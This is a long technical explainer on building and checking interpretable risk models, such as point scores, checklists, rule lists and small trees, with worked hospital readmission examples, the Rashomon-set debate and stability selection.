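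SLIM gives a yes or a no, and many users want a risk. For them Ustun and Rudin developed RiskSLIM, which replaces the share of misclassified patients with the error measure of logistic regression:

minimise: average logistic error + C × (number of features used)

on condition that: all points are whole numbers, for example from −5 to 5

Minimising this error tends to make the risks well calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent have the outcome. The builder can add conditions here as well, such as "use at most three age thresholds" or "if sex is in the model, include blood pressure too".

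The logistic error is curved, which slows the search. RiskSLIM approximates it from below with flat surfaces, called cutting planes, that each touch the curve at one point. Since no plane rises above the true error, the best value under the planes is a lower limit on what any score can achieve. Older versions of this technique must solve a full integer program after adding each plane, and each program is harder than the last. RiskSLIM adds planes during a single branch-and-bound search. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, the older version stalled at its 86th plane and still had a poor score after six hours. On the same data, RiskSLIM came within 10 percent of the optimum in 9 minutes and found the best score in just under four hours.

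The proof of optimality is useful when a score performs badly, because it shows that no other score meeting the conditions fits the training data better. The hospital then has to relax one of the conditions or choose another kind of model. With a rounded score, the builder can't tell whether the rounding or the conditions caused the poor performance.

FasterRisk gives up that proof for speed and treats the multiplier as something to optimise:

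1. It builds a sparse logistic regression one feature at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each size, where stepwise selection keeps only one.
2. It swaps single features in and out to collect other models that fit almost as well, a sample from what statisticians call the Rashomon set.
3. For each of these models it tries about 20 multipliers. At each multiplier it rounds the coefficients one by one, choosing up or down so that the errors offset each other.

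Liu and colleagues compared the methods by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person with the outcome than to one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. FasterRisk had the highest AUC on all six datasets they plotted and finished within minutes. On one dataset of loan applicants, RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute limit with as few as two features, and it remained well behind FasterRisk even with an hour. FasterRisk can beat a provably optimal RiskSLIM score because the multiplier gives it many more scores to choose from.

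FasterRisk also produces a collection of scores to choose from. On data about breast biopsies, it produced two five-line scores with test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One uses an oval shape as a sign that a lesion is harmless, while the other doesn't use shape as a sign of harmlessness and adds a second age threshold. A radiologist can choose between them on medical grounds because they are almost equally accurate.

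For a hospital with three or four well-understood features, select, regress and round is a sensible start, and running FasterRisk afterwards will show whether the simpler method lost much accuracy. RiskSLIM or SLIM is worth the longer running time when the score has to meet conditions that rounding could break.

### Checklists from language-model agents

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, think even these scores are too hard to use at the bedside, because people make mistakes when adding 5 and subtracting 3 under pressure. Their system, AgentScore, builds checklists in which every item is worth one point. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who showed in 1979 that equal weights often predict about as well as the best possible ones.

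Because the weights are fixed, the score's accuracy depends on the choice of items. Earlier methods chose items from a ready-made list, but a useful item may be a ratio of two measurements or a change since last week, and there are too many of these to try them all. AgentScore has a language model propose candidates within a fixed set of formats. The model receives descriptions of the data and summary statistics, never individual records. Ordinary software then tests each candidate on patient data and discards any that predict poorly or overlap too much with items already accepted. A second agent rejects items that make no medical sense. A third assembles a short checklist and revises it in response to test results, while software sets the number of points that counts as high risk.

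Across eight hospital prediction tasks, the checklists averaged an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. AutoScore, which builds point scores with wider ranges, reached 0.72. When a language model wrote checklists without the software tests, the average fell to 0.59, so most of the value comes from checking the proposals against data. The lead over FasterRisk may come more from the newly constructed items than from the one-point format, since FasterRisk was limited to fixed features.

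One checklist estimates the risk of death for people with cystic fibrosis from FEV₁, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the expected value. It gives a point for each of the following, and two points mean high risk:

- FEV₁ at least 15 percent below the best of the past five years
- FEV₁ of 50 percent or less
- FEV₁ of 30 percent or less
- at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home.

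Anyone at 30 percent or less meets two items at once and is therefore at high risk. The checklist in effect gives severe lung disease two points by listing it twice. The item about decline also requires someone to search five years of records and calculate a percentage, which takes more effort than adding a 3 and a 2. In a survey, 18 clinicians preferred to deploy the AgentScore checklist over a FasterRisk score in 81 percent of comparisons. They were told to assume equal accuracy and were giving opinions about the scores, so the survey doesn't establish that they would make fewer errors with one-point items.

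### Rule lists

The user of a rule list reads down to the first rule that fits and stops there. The stroke model mentioned earlier as an example of a simulatable model comes from *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues published in 2015. Its seven lines are:

1. If the patient has hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and is over 60, the risk is 58.9 percent.
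2. Otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder, it is 47.8 percent.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had a transient ischaemic attack, it is 23.8 percent.
4. Otherwise, if a carotid artery is blocked or narrowed without infarction, it is 15.8 percent.
5. Otherwise, if the patient has an altered state of consciousness and is over 60, it is 16.0 percent.
6. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger, it is 4.6 percent.
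7. Otherwise, it is 8.7 percent.

A 66-year-old whose only relevant condition is a past transient ischaemic attack stops at line 3. Without the attack, the same patient would go on to line 6, which gives a risk of 4.6 percent. Each line must be read with the earlier ones, because it applies only to people who match none of them. The 4.6 percent in line 6 is therefore the risk for atrial fibrillation patients under 70 who have none of the listed problems, not for all those under 70.

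The algorithm started from more than 4,000 candidate features, mostly drugs and diagnoses. It first collected conditions that were common enough in the records to be useful. It then sampled many possible lists, favouring those that fit the data and were short. In cross-validation on the 12,586 patients, the average AUCs were:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression with a lasso penalty | 0.767 |
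| Rule list | 0.756 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
| Greedy decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a longer successor to CHADS₂ | 0.677 |

The rule list performed about 0.02 worse than the random forest but clearly better than the scores doctors were using. However, it had an advantage over those scores because it was trained on data from the same database used to test it, while CHADS₂ was developed elsewhere and had not been fitted to that database.

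Letham and colleagues' sampling method isn't guaranteed to find the best rule list. A later program, CORELS, always finds the best list that can be built from a given set of candidate rules. According to Vidal and Ferry, it can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a small number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Small trees and how to grow them

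A tree can use different variables for different patients. In the six-leaf readmission tree used earlier to compare units of size, a patient who has two emergency admissions and a five-day stay and lives alone reaches a leaf with a risk of 27 percent after two splits. If the same patient lived with someone, a third split, on length of stay, would lead to a leaf with a risk of 17 percent, 10 percentage points lower. Living with someone makes no difference for a patient with at most one emergency admission and a short stay, because the tree doesn't use that variable for them. A point score would have to give living alone the same weight for both patients.

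Builders who want a small tree can charge for each leaf:

minimise: share of cases misclassified + λ × (number of leaves)

With λ at 0.005, an extra leaf has to correct at least 5 cases in 1,000 to be worth keeping.

The standard way to grow a tree is greedy. The algorithm picks the single question that best separates the cases, divides them by the answer, and repeats this in each group without reconsidering earlier choices. This works badly when two questions are useful only together. In a made-up example, 40 of 80 past patients came back to hospital. Those who came back either lived alone without visits from a nurse, or lived with others and received visits because they were very ill. Each of the four combinations of living arrangement and nurse visits has 20 patients. Neither fact separates the patients by itself. Half of those living alone came back, as did half of those living with others,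 and the split is the same for patients with and without nurse visits.

Suppose that length of stay is a weak clue that classifies 48 of the 80 correctly. A greedy algorithm splits on it first, because it is the only first split that reduces errors. No second split reduces them further, so the algorithm may stop with two leaves and 32 errors. If it continues, it needs eight leaves to classify everybody correctly. The best tree splits on living alone and then on visits, and makes no errors with four leaves. With λ at 0.01, its total is 0.04, while the two-leaf tree has 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42.

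Optimal methods such as GOSDT, from 2020, consider all trees but avoid most of the work in two ways. First, they store the best subtree for each group of cases, so they solve each group only once. For example, splitting on living alone and then on visits produces the same four groups as splitting in the opposite order. Second, they discard many trees at once, as branch and bound does with subsets of features. For example, splitting a leaf adds at least λ to the objective and can remove at most the errors in that leaf, so the program need not split a leaf whose errors amount to less than λ.

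The search still slows down as the number of features and possible cut-offs grows. Vidal and Ferry describe several successors, including SPLIT, which uses exact search near the top of the tree and greedy search near the leaves. They also report that, in several studies, optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones. An optimal tree takes no longer to read than a greedy tree of the same size.

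### Trees that reach urgent cases first

In an emergency department, staff want to identify the sickest patients after one or two questions. Training a tree for accuracy with the usual penalty per leaf doesn't ensure this. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) adds a condition for this purpose. Whenever one answer to a question leads straight to a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of any leaf further down the other branch.

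The readmission tree breaks this condition. For patients with at most one emergency admission, a short stay leads directly to a leaf with a 10 percent risk, while a long stay leads to another question, with leaves at 22 and 16 percent, so staff would finish with the low-risk patients first. The stroke list also fails, but only narrowly, because its risks rise slightly from line 4 to line 5 and again at the end.

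Babbar and colleagues' algorithm lists all falling trees whose objective is close to the best. It penalizes each question whose answers both lead to further questions, rather than each leaf, so a high penalty pushes the tree towards a plain list. They tested it on 21 datasets, mostly against trees without the falling condition. On heart disease data, falling trees needed an average of 2.7 questions for people who had the disease and missed 20 percent of them, compared with 3.3 questions and 24 percent for ordinary trees. Their overall error was slightly higher. On mushroom data, falling trees needed about one fewer question per positive case but missed 3.4 percent of those cases, compared with 1.4 percent. On loan data, they needed more questions than ordinary trees. The condition is therefore worth trying when urgent cases must be identified quickly, but the builder has to check how many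 of those cases the tree misses.

### Rules learned by a small neural network

Trees and lists join conditions mainly with "and". *TT-SPARSE* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) trains a small neural network that can learn rules with both "and" and "or". Each unit may use only a few yes-or-no inputs, say four, and gives a yes-or-no output. Four inputs have 16 combinations, so after training a program can list the unit's output for each and condense the table into a short logical rule. Gradual adjustment can't choose the four inputs, for the same reason it can't minimise an L0 count. During training, the method therefore calculates its adjustments as if each input were partly selected, but each unit still uses exactly four inputs when the network makes predictions.

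The method's models vary greatly in size. On data about reoffending, its model had 9 conditions and an AUC of 0.73. On data about bank marketing, its model had 112 conditions and an AUC of 0.91, while GOSDT's tree had 5 conditions and an AUC of 0.67. Over 14 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the method had the best average rank among nine interpretable methods, and GOSDT ranked near the bottom. However, AUC is a harsh measure for small trees because a tree with four leaves can give only four different risks, which leaves many people tied. GOSDT also minimises misclassification rather than maximising AUC. All three authors are affiliated with a company that uses the method commercially.

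Soegeng and colleagues treat 50 conditions as the limit of what people can understand. They cite Lage and colleagues, but those experiments found no size at which accuracy fell significantly. Two other features matter more for working by hand. First, the final step multiplies each rule by a decimal weight and applies the logistic curve, which again requires a calculator. Second, to shorten the rules, the program may assign any answer to combinations that never occurred in the training data. A patient with such a combination could get one answer from the network and another from the printed rules, so the hospital should use the printed rules, as with any shortened formula.

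### Choosing a form

The choice between a score and a tree depends first on how the features combine. If ten facts each add about the same amount to the risk, a score needs ten lines, but a tree that distinguishes every total has to test all ten facts on every path and ends with 1,024 leaves. By contrast, no pair of point values can reproduce the pattern in the 80 patients from the tree example, because each fact alone would have to push the total over the threshold while both together stayed below it. Builders can fit both forms and compare their errors on new patients. They need separate tests to find out how either form compares with a much larger model and which form people follow more reliably.

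| Form | Suits | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | Effects that mostly add up, and users who want to see how much each fact counts | Footnotes such as "only if the patient lives alone"; patients with the same total but very different outcomes |
| One-point checklist | Users in a hurry or without the card | Several items about one measurement; items that need a calculation of their own |
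| Rule list | A few distinct high-risk groups that staff should find quickly | A last line that catches most of the people who go on to have the outcome |
| Small tree | Facts that matter for some people and not for others | The same question on nearly every branch |

If the same question appears on nearly every branch of a tree, its effect is probably about the same for everyone, and a point score could include it once. A rule list whose last line catches most of the cases does not separate out the high-risk groups, and adding more lines above it will make the list longer for the people who reach that last line, whom the list already serves worst.

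## Checking the accuracy lost and whether the selected features can be trusted

Once the hospital has a point score or a small tree, the builder has to check how much accuracy the model lost by being small. The builder also has to check whether its features mean what they seem to mean, because a model can predict well and still mislead people who read its coefficients.

### Plotting error against size

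To measure the cost, the builder fits the best model of each size, from one feature upwards, and measures each model's error on a set of test patients. A strong model with no size limit, such as a random forest, then makes predictions for the same patients. In an invented example, a random forest that uses all hundred facts misclassifies 19.8 percent of patients, and the point scores do as follows:

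| Features in the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients misclassified | 26.0% | 23.1% | 21.7% | 21.0% | 20.6% | 20.5% | 20.6% |

The curve is almost flat after five features, so a longer score would give the nurse more work for hardly any gain. The five-feature score's error rate is 0.8 percentage points higher than the forest's. If the builder used this table to choose the size, the final comparison needs a fresh set of patients, because the chosen size may have performed best partly by chance.

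A gap this small may also be due to chance. With 1,000 test patients, 0.8 points is 8 patients. Suppose the two models disagree on 60 patients, and the forest is right on 34 of them and the score on 26. If each model were equally likely to be right whenever they disagreed, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about √60, or roughly 8 patients. With 20,000 test patients and the same proportions, the gap would be 160 patients and the chance variation about 35, so the hospital could be confident that the loss was real.

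An average can hide a large loss of accuracy for a few people. Murdoch and colleagues warn that a much higher error for one class of cases may be a problem even if overall accuracy is good. Since the lasso tends to drop rare conditions, the builder should compare the two models separately on patients who have them.

If the gap is large, two more models help to locate the cause. Suppose that the results were:

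| Model | Features | Patients misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | 5 | 25% |
| Logistic regression | 100 | 24% |
| Random forest | The same 5 | 21% |
| Random forest | 100 | 20% |

Adding 95 features reduces the error by only 1 point, whereas letting the same five features combine freely reduces it by 4 points. The score's accuracy is therefore limited more by how it combines the features than by which ones it uses, and a small tree or an additive model might recover much of the loss.

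### The dispute over the cost

Murdoch and colleagues expect interpretable models to lose accuracy on some complex datasets. Restricting a model's form leaves fewer models to choose from, so they recommend doing so mainly where the underlying relationship is fairly simple. The statistician Leo Breiman made the stronger claim in 2001 that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

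In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that the conflict does not exist for most tables of data with noisy outcomes, where very sparse models do about as well as black boxes. An outcome is noisy if the features don't determine it, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. Images are not noisy in this sense, because the photograph itself determines whether it contains a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. Since Murdoch and colleagues give image analysis as their example of a complex setting, the two sides disagree less than their general statements suggest.

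Rudin and Breiman also mean different things by "simple". Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimised trees, and suspects that Breiman meant only linear models and greedily grown trees. Rudin agrees that linear models are often too simple. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a single coefficient for age can't represent.

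Some of Rudin's evidence comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores and replied to Breiman at the time. Hoadley found that all his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data, and that a scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. This is good evidence that the network's extra complexity did not improve its performance, but weaker evidence about models people can work by hand, since 27 features are several times as many as a nurse could use in a minute.

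### Why a good simple model may exist

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into an argument for simple models. They define:

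Rashomon set = all models of a given kind whose training error ≤ lowest training error + θ

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of the whole collection of models

The builder chooses the margin θ (theta), for example 1 percentage point. Suppose one in every hundred complex models is in the set, and the simple models are like 500 random draws from the complex ones. The chance that no simple model is in the set is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. But Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that simple models are not random draws, so they also prove results that don't depend on this assumption.

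One theorem supposes that at least one simple model has a true error (its average error over all possible cases) within γ of the best complex model's. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of n training cases:

lowest training error of any simple model ≤ true error of the best complex model + γ + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2n)

The theorem applies to an error measure that runs from 0 to 1. With 10,000 patients and both γ and ε at 0.01, the square root is about 0.015. The best simple model's training error would then be at most 2.5 percentage points above the best complex model's true error. However, the theorem assumes that a good simple model exists, which is what the builder wants to find out. Nobody can check this assumption directly because true errors are unknown.

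Another theorem proves that good simple models exist if three conditions hold. The error measure must change smoothly as predictions change, the Rashomon set must be large enough to hold several separate clusters of similar models, and every model in the set must have a simple model close to it. Each cluster then contains at least one simple model.

A collection of "simple" models that satisfies the last condition may consist of models too large for anyone to follow. Semenova, Rudin and Parr list known results about how well simple functions approximate complicated ones. In one of them, a function with N flat pieces, like a tree with N leaves, approximates a smooth function of d features with an error of at most a constant times N^(−1/d). Halving that guaranteed error requires twice as many pieces with one feature, but 1,024 times as many with ten. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real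 data may need far fewer pieces.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, ask why Rashomon sets are often large in medicine, lending and criminal justice. They propose a path with four steps:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes each model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
2. Models that fit one sample therefore do worse on new cases.
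3. The builder notices this in cross-validation and chooses a simpler kind of model, such as shallower trees.
4. Among the simpler models, a larger share are nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler one may be good too.

Noise also directly brings models' error rates closer together. Suppose two models misclassify 10 and 15 percent of cases, and chance events then reverse one outcome in five. The first model's error becomes 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26 percent, and the second's becomes 29 percent. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 3, so a margin of 3 points now includes both models.

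Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved the fourth step for fully grown trees under certain assumptions, and found the same pattern on 19 datasets. When they randomly reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of near-optimal trees rose on average. They say the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is still mostly experimental. The two papers also don't combine into a single proof, because the 2019 theorem about clusters requires a smooth error measure, while most of the later results use the number of mistakes, which changes in jumps.

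The argument also weakens as the dataset grows. Noise favours simple models partly because a small sample can't show which complex model is right. A hospital with millions of records might find a real accuracy gap that one with a few thousand could not detect.

Before starting a long search for a small model, a builder can look for signs of a large Rashomon set by training several very different kinds of model, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. Rudin, Chen and colleagues pass on the rule of thumb that the set tends to be large when these models perform similarly. Similar performance doesn't guarantee that a model with five features will do as well.

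### Measured losses

Babbar and colleagues compared their falling trees with rule lists, which are more restricted, on 21 datasets, and the results allow a rough test of the noise argument. On the 11 datasets where the trees misclassified at least 29 percent of cases, switching to lists raised the error by at most about 4 percentage points, and on two of them the lists did better. On the other ten, where the trees misclassified about 20 percent or less, lists raised the error by between 1 and 26 points, and by at least 8 points on six of them. The simpler models therefore lost little accuracy where outcomes were hard to predict and often lost much more where they were not, as the noise argument suggests. However, high error doesn't always come from noise. One of the 11 datasets, Monks2, is an artificial logic puzzle that doesn't suit short trees.

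*XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression and decision trees with XGBoost, which combines many trees and is a standard choice for tables of data. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. On four of seven datasets, the better of the two interpretable models scored within 0.04 of XGBoost. On the other three, it fell short by 0.04, 0.10 and 0.19. Logistic regression was more than 0.4 behind on those three, so a decision tree would have avoided most of its loss. These figures support Rudin's warning about linear models, but on one dataset neither interpretable model came close to XGBoost.

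Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines (additive models built from many small trees) and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits) usually did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead, and the measured properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which would do best, so a hospital predicting readmission has to try several methods. The benchmark compares interpretable methods only with one another, so it can't settle the dispute over lost accuracy.

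Some "interpretable" models are reported to lose little accuracy, but people can't run them themselves. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts by averaging the known outcomes of past cases, using weights that anyone can inspect. Its accuracy averaged 82.88 percent on 55 datasets, within 0.2 percent of the neural network it is based on. A doctor could see which past patients counted most towards a prediction, but could not work out the prediction by hand because a large network still calculates the weights.

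For a noisy outcome such as readmission, the evidence suggests that the accuracy loss will be small if the builder tries more than one form. This isn't certain, though, and plotting the curve takes little effort for a model the hospital may use for years.

### Sending hard cases to a larger model

If the loss is too large, the hospital can use the small model for some patients and a black box for the rest. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, let each leaf of a tree either make a prediction or pass the case on. In their simplest method, the computer grows an ordinary tree and then passes on the cases in a leaf if:

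black box's errors in the leaf + λ × cases in the leaf < tree's errors in the leaf

Here λ is the penalty, counted in errors, for each case that loses its explanation. Suppose λ is 0.05 and a leaf holds 100 patients, of whom the tree misclassifies 30 and the black box 18. Sending them to the black box gives 18 errors plus a penalty of 0.05 × 100 = 5, for a total of 23. This is less than 30, so the black box classifies these patients. In another leaf of 100, the tree makes 12 errors and the black box 10. Using the black box there would give a total of 15, so the tree classifies those patients.

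Schwartz and colleagues also tried two methods that take the black box into account while growing the tree. Across 15 datasets, all the methods had overall scores within 0.6 points of one another. The researchers proved that the simplest method can't do much worse than the best possible tree if the black box is about equally accurate everywhere. With that method, average accuracy was about 85.4 percent when the tree had to handle at least a quarter of the training cases and 83.9 percent when it had to handle at least three-quarters.

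They also applied the method to photographs of 200 bird species. A neural network first detected 112 features with ordinary names, and a tree then either used these to name the species or passed the photograph to another network. The tree classified 57 percent of the photographs, and the combined system was as accurate as an existing one that used about 60,000 parameters for the step from features to species. Even for that 57 percent, people could follow only the step from features to species, because a network had detected the features. The tree was also eight questions deep, so it could have up to 256 leaves.

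A tree that passes some cases to a black box suits a hospital that wants explanations for as many patients as possible, but not a court, where every defendant may want to contest the result. A defendant whose case went to the black box would learn why the tree passed it on, but not how the black box reached its prediction. These would tend to be the cases that are hardest to predict with the tree, where a check by a person may matter most.

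### Correlated features and reversed signs

A coefficient always describes what the model does. If living alone adds 6 points in the readmission formula, every patient who lives alone gets 6 extra points. But the coefficient may be a poor guide to what would happen if that patient started living with someone, because it also reflects factors the model leaves out.

Suppose that a patient's outcome depends on how ill the patient is and how much treatment the patient gets:

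harm = 1 × severity − 0.6 × treatment + random variation

Both features are standardised. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so the correlation between the features is 0.9. If the model includes only treatment, its coefficient has to stand in for severity as well. A patient who gets 1 unit more treatment is on average 0.9 units more severely ill, so the coefficient becomes:

−0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = +0.3

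Treatment now appears harmful, even though it helps. The model's predictions are still useful as long as doctors keep treating patients as before, because heavily treated patients did have worse outcomes. The danger is that someone will read the coefficient as advice and withhold treatment to lower the score.

A coefficient of zero can be just as misleading. If the model may use only one of the two features, severity is the better choice, with a coefficient of 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46. Severity alone accounts for 0.46², or 0.21, of the variance in harm, compared with 0.28 for both features together. Treatment then has a coefficient of zero, even though its effect is more than half as strong as severity's. The lasso also leaves treatment out at every penalty strength between 0.06 and 0.46. The zero means only that, once severity is in the model, adding treatment improves the prediction too little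 to justify another feature.

The same mechanism explains the change of sign in Lipton's example of flu vaccination. Take 1,000 invented people, half of them vulnerable because of age or weak immunity. Vaccination cuts everybody's risk by a third, but vulnerable people are much more likely to have it:

| Group | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
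| Others | 100 | 4 (4%) | 400 | 24 (6%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 84 (16.8%) | 500 | 54 (10.8%) |

Vaccination has a negative coefficient when the model includes a feature for vulnerability, but the coefficient becomes positive if the builder removes that feature to shorten the model.

The choice of features was central to a dispute in the lawsuit over Harvard University's admissions, which Murdoch and colleagues discuss. In an early logistic regression by the university's own researchers, Asian applicants who were not from low-income families had a statistically significant coefficient of −0.418. Harvard's expert later added other variables and found no significant effect. The plaintiff's expert built on the early analysis and argued that subjective "personal ratings" also seemed to hurt Asian applicants. If so, a model that adjusts for such ratings could hide part of the effect in question.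 Analysts can't determine from statistics alone which variables belong in the model, and Murdoch and colleagues consider both sides' analyses flawed because such coefficients show association at best.

Rudin recommends separate methods for questions about causes. One is to match people who are almost identical except for the feature in question and compare their outcomes. Matching can work only if the records include whatever else makes the groups differ, so it would fail in the treatment example if nobody had recorded severity.

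### Refitting to see which features stay

Chance can also decide which features a model includes. A builder can check for this by fitting the model again to slightly different data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, developed a systematic way to do this for any method that selects features. As *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes it, the procedure is:

1. Draw a random half of the cases.
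2. Run the lasso, or another method, on that half and note which features it selects.
3. Repeat this many times. About 100 repetitions work well in practice.
4. Calculate the share of repetitions in which each feature appears, and keep those above a threshold.

The threshold controls how many irrelevant features get through, as *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) explains. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's limit on the expected number is:

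q² ÷ ((2 × threshold − 1) × p)

Here p is the number of candidate features and q is the average number selected each time. If the method picks five features out of a hundred and the threshold is 0.75, the limit is 25 ÷ 50, or half a feature. The formula assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected and that the method does no worse than guessing.

For the readmission score, 100 repetitions might give:

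| Feature | Repetitions that selected it |
|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 98 |
| Lives alone | 84 |
| Cost of care | 53 |
| Days in hospital | 46 |
| Blood sodium | 21 |

Emergency admissions and living alone pass a threshold of 0.75. Blood sodium falls below it because too few of the models select it, so nobody should draw conclusions from its coefficient. Cost of care and days in hospital also fall below the threshold, but because they substitute for each other. Suppose that they never appear together and that one or the other is in 99 of the 100 models. The models then consistently use some measure of how long or intensive the stay was, but the two features split the selections. The builder can keep days in hospital, which nurses know, and tell users that cost would have worked about as well.

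The builder should also record each coefficient's sign and size in every repetition, since a feature can be selected every time even if its coefficient changes sign. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting coefficients at all if small changes in the data change the set of selected features.

Some datasets yield almost no stable features. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) applied the procedure to data on 4,088 genes that might affect the production of riboflavin (vitamin B2). Only four genes appeared in more than half of the repetitions, and the most frequent appeared in 61 percent. The overall measure of stability never reached the paper's threshold of 0.75. A single lasso fit to the same data would still have produced a list of genes, and a biologist could not have told from that list that another sample might give a different one.

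A stable result can still be misleading. In the treatment example, a model without severity gives treatment the wrong sign in nearly every repetition if there are enough patients. Refitting detects features that depend on the particular sample. To find out whether a coefficient depends on a missing feature, the builder has to add plausible features back and see whether the coefficient's sign or size changes.

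### Many models, many stories

Even on the same data, several models may fit almost equally well and suggest different explanations. Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests but lead to different conclusions about how the world works. Modern software can count such models. In experiments by Babbar and colleagues, there were on average about 1,248 near-optimal falling trees for the COMPAS data on reoffending and 538 for the FICO data on credit, but only one for the mushroom data, where the outcome is much easier to predict.

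Noisy data make it likely that a short, accurate model exists, but also that many other accurate models exist with different features, which is the Rashomon effect. A builder who finds one of the 1,248 trees can use it to predict reoffending, but has learned little about whether its features matter more than those in the other trees.

Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individuals. Semenova, Chen and colleagues proved a limit on how often this happens. If e is the lowest error plus the margin θ, then the average share of cases on which two models in the Rashomon set disagree is at most:

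2 × e × (1 − e) + 2 × θ

The average covers pairs of models with distinct patterns of predictions. With a margin of 1 point, the limit on average disagreement is about 13 percent if the best model misclassifies 5 percent of cases, and about 45 percent if it misclassifies 30 percent. The actual disagreement may be much lower, but a defendant labelled high-risk could reasonably ask how many equally accurate models would have given a different label.

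To learn which features matter, the builder can look at all the good models instead of one. Rudin describes a method that finds many good models on many resampled versions of the data and reports the range of each feature's importance across them. The hospital could do a simpler version by listing every near-optimal set of five features and counting how many sets include each feature. If all of them include emergency admissions, no five-feature model of that kind can be near-optimal without that feature. If half include living alone, the hospital may choose a model that uses it, but should not tell patients that it has been shown to cause readmission.

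### Features that nobody can read

A short model explains little if its users don't understand the features. Suppose that a one-feature model says:

risk in percent = 12 + 3 × component 1

A count of a model's size should include the work needed to produce its features. This model has only one coefficient, for Component 1, but Component 1 is a weighted sum of 40 laboratory results, which a program constructed to capture as much of their variation as possible. Anyone who works out the prediction from the original results has to do 40 multiplications first, and the total has no name that a doctor would recognise.

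Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) report in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that confusion about features was a major obstacle in all five fields where they had introduced models to experts. One model, a lasso with more than 400 features, helped social workers decide whether to investigate possible child abuse. Although people had chosen its features by hand and described them in ordinary language, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation. Some features were worded awkwardly, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed unrelated to abuse.

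The best remedy depended on the users. For online courses, Zytek and colleagues found it helpful to combine several measurements into a familiar idea such as "participation". But doctors assessing the risk of complications after heart surgery found some summary features harder to interpret than the original signals, and analysts looking for attacks on computer networks preferred the raw activity logs. Users also need to know when software has filled in a missing value, because they may otherwise mistake it for a real measurement.

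Builders can undo many of the transformations they made for the computer. For example, they can replace a row of yes-or-no codes with the category that applies. It also helps to ask a few users what each feature means and whether they expect it to raise or lower the risk. If a feature's plus or minus sign surprises a nurse, the cause may be a badly worded feature, a missing one or a real discovery, and the builder should find out which before the card goes into use.

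Good features can also reduce the loss of accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues describe a project to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, which is difficult because clouds and ice look alike. The researchers explored the data, consulted climate scientists and found three features that were enough to separate cloudy from clear areas. The results of a simple statistical model that used only those three features closely matched experts' labels.

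## Testing whether people can predict what the model will do

People may misread a score even when it is short, accurate and made of familiar features, as happened in the written summary of the sleep apnoea score. A simulation test can catch such mistakes before the model is used. The builder shows people new cases, asks them what the model will output for each, and compares their answers with its actual output.

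### How to run the test

Suppose that the readmission model flags every patient whose predicted risk is above a certain limit. A test of the nurses' card could go as follows:

1. Recruit nurses from the wards that will use the card.
2. Divide them at random into two groups. Show both groups the same ten past patients with the model's prediction for each, but give the card to only one group.
3. Choose test patients whom neither group has seen, and include far more of the model's mistakes than would occur by chance.
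4. Ask forward questions, such as whether the model will flag this patient. Then ask counterfactual ones, such as whether the flag would remain if the patient lived with someone, or which single change would remove it.
5. Require an answer to every question, and record whether it is correct and how long it took.
6. Compare the two groups, separately for each kind of question.

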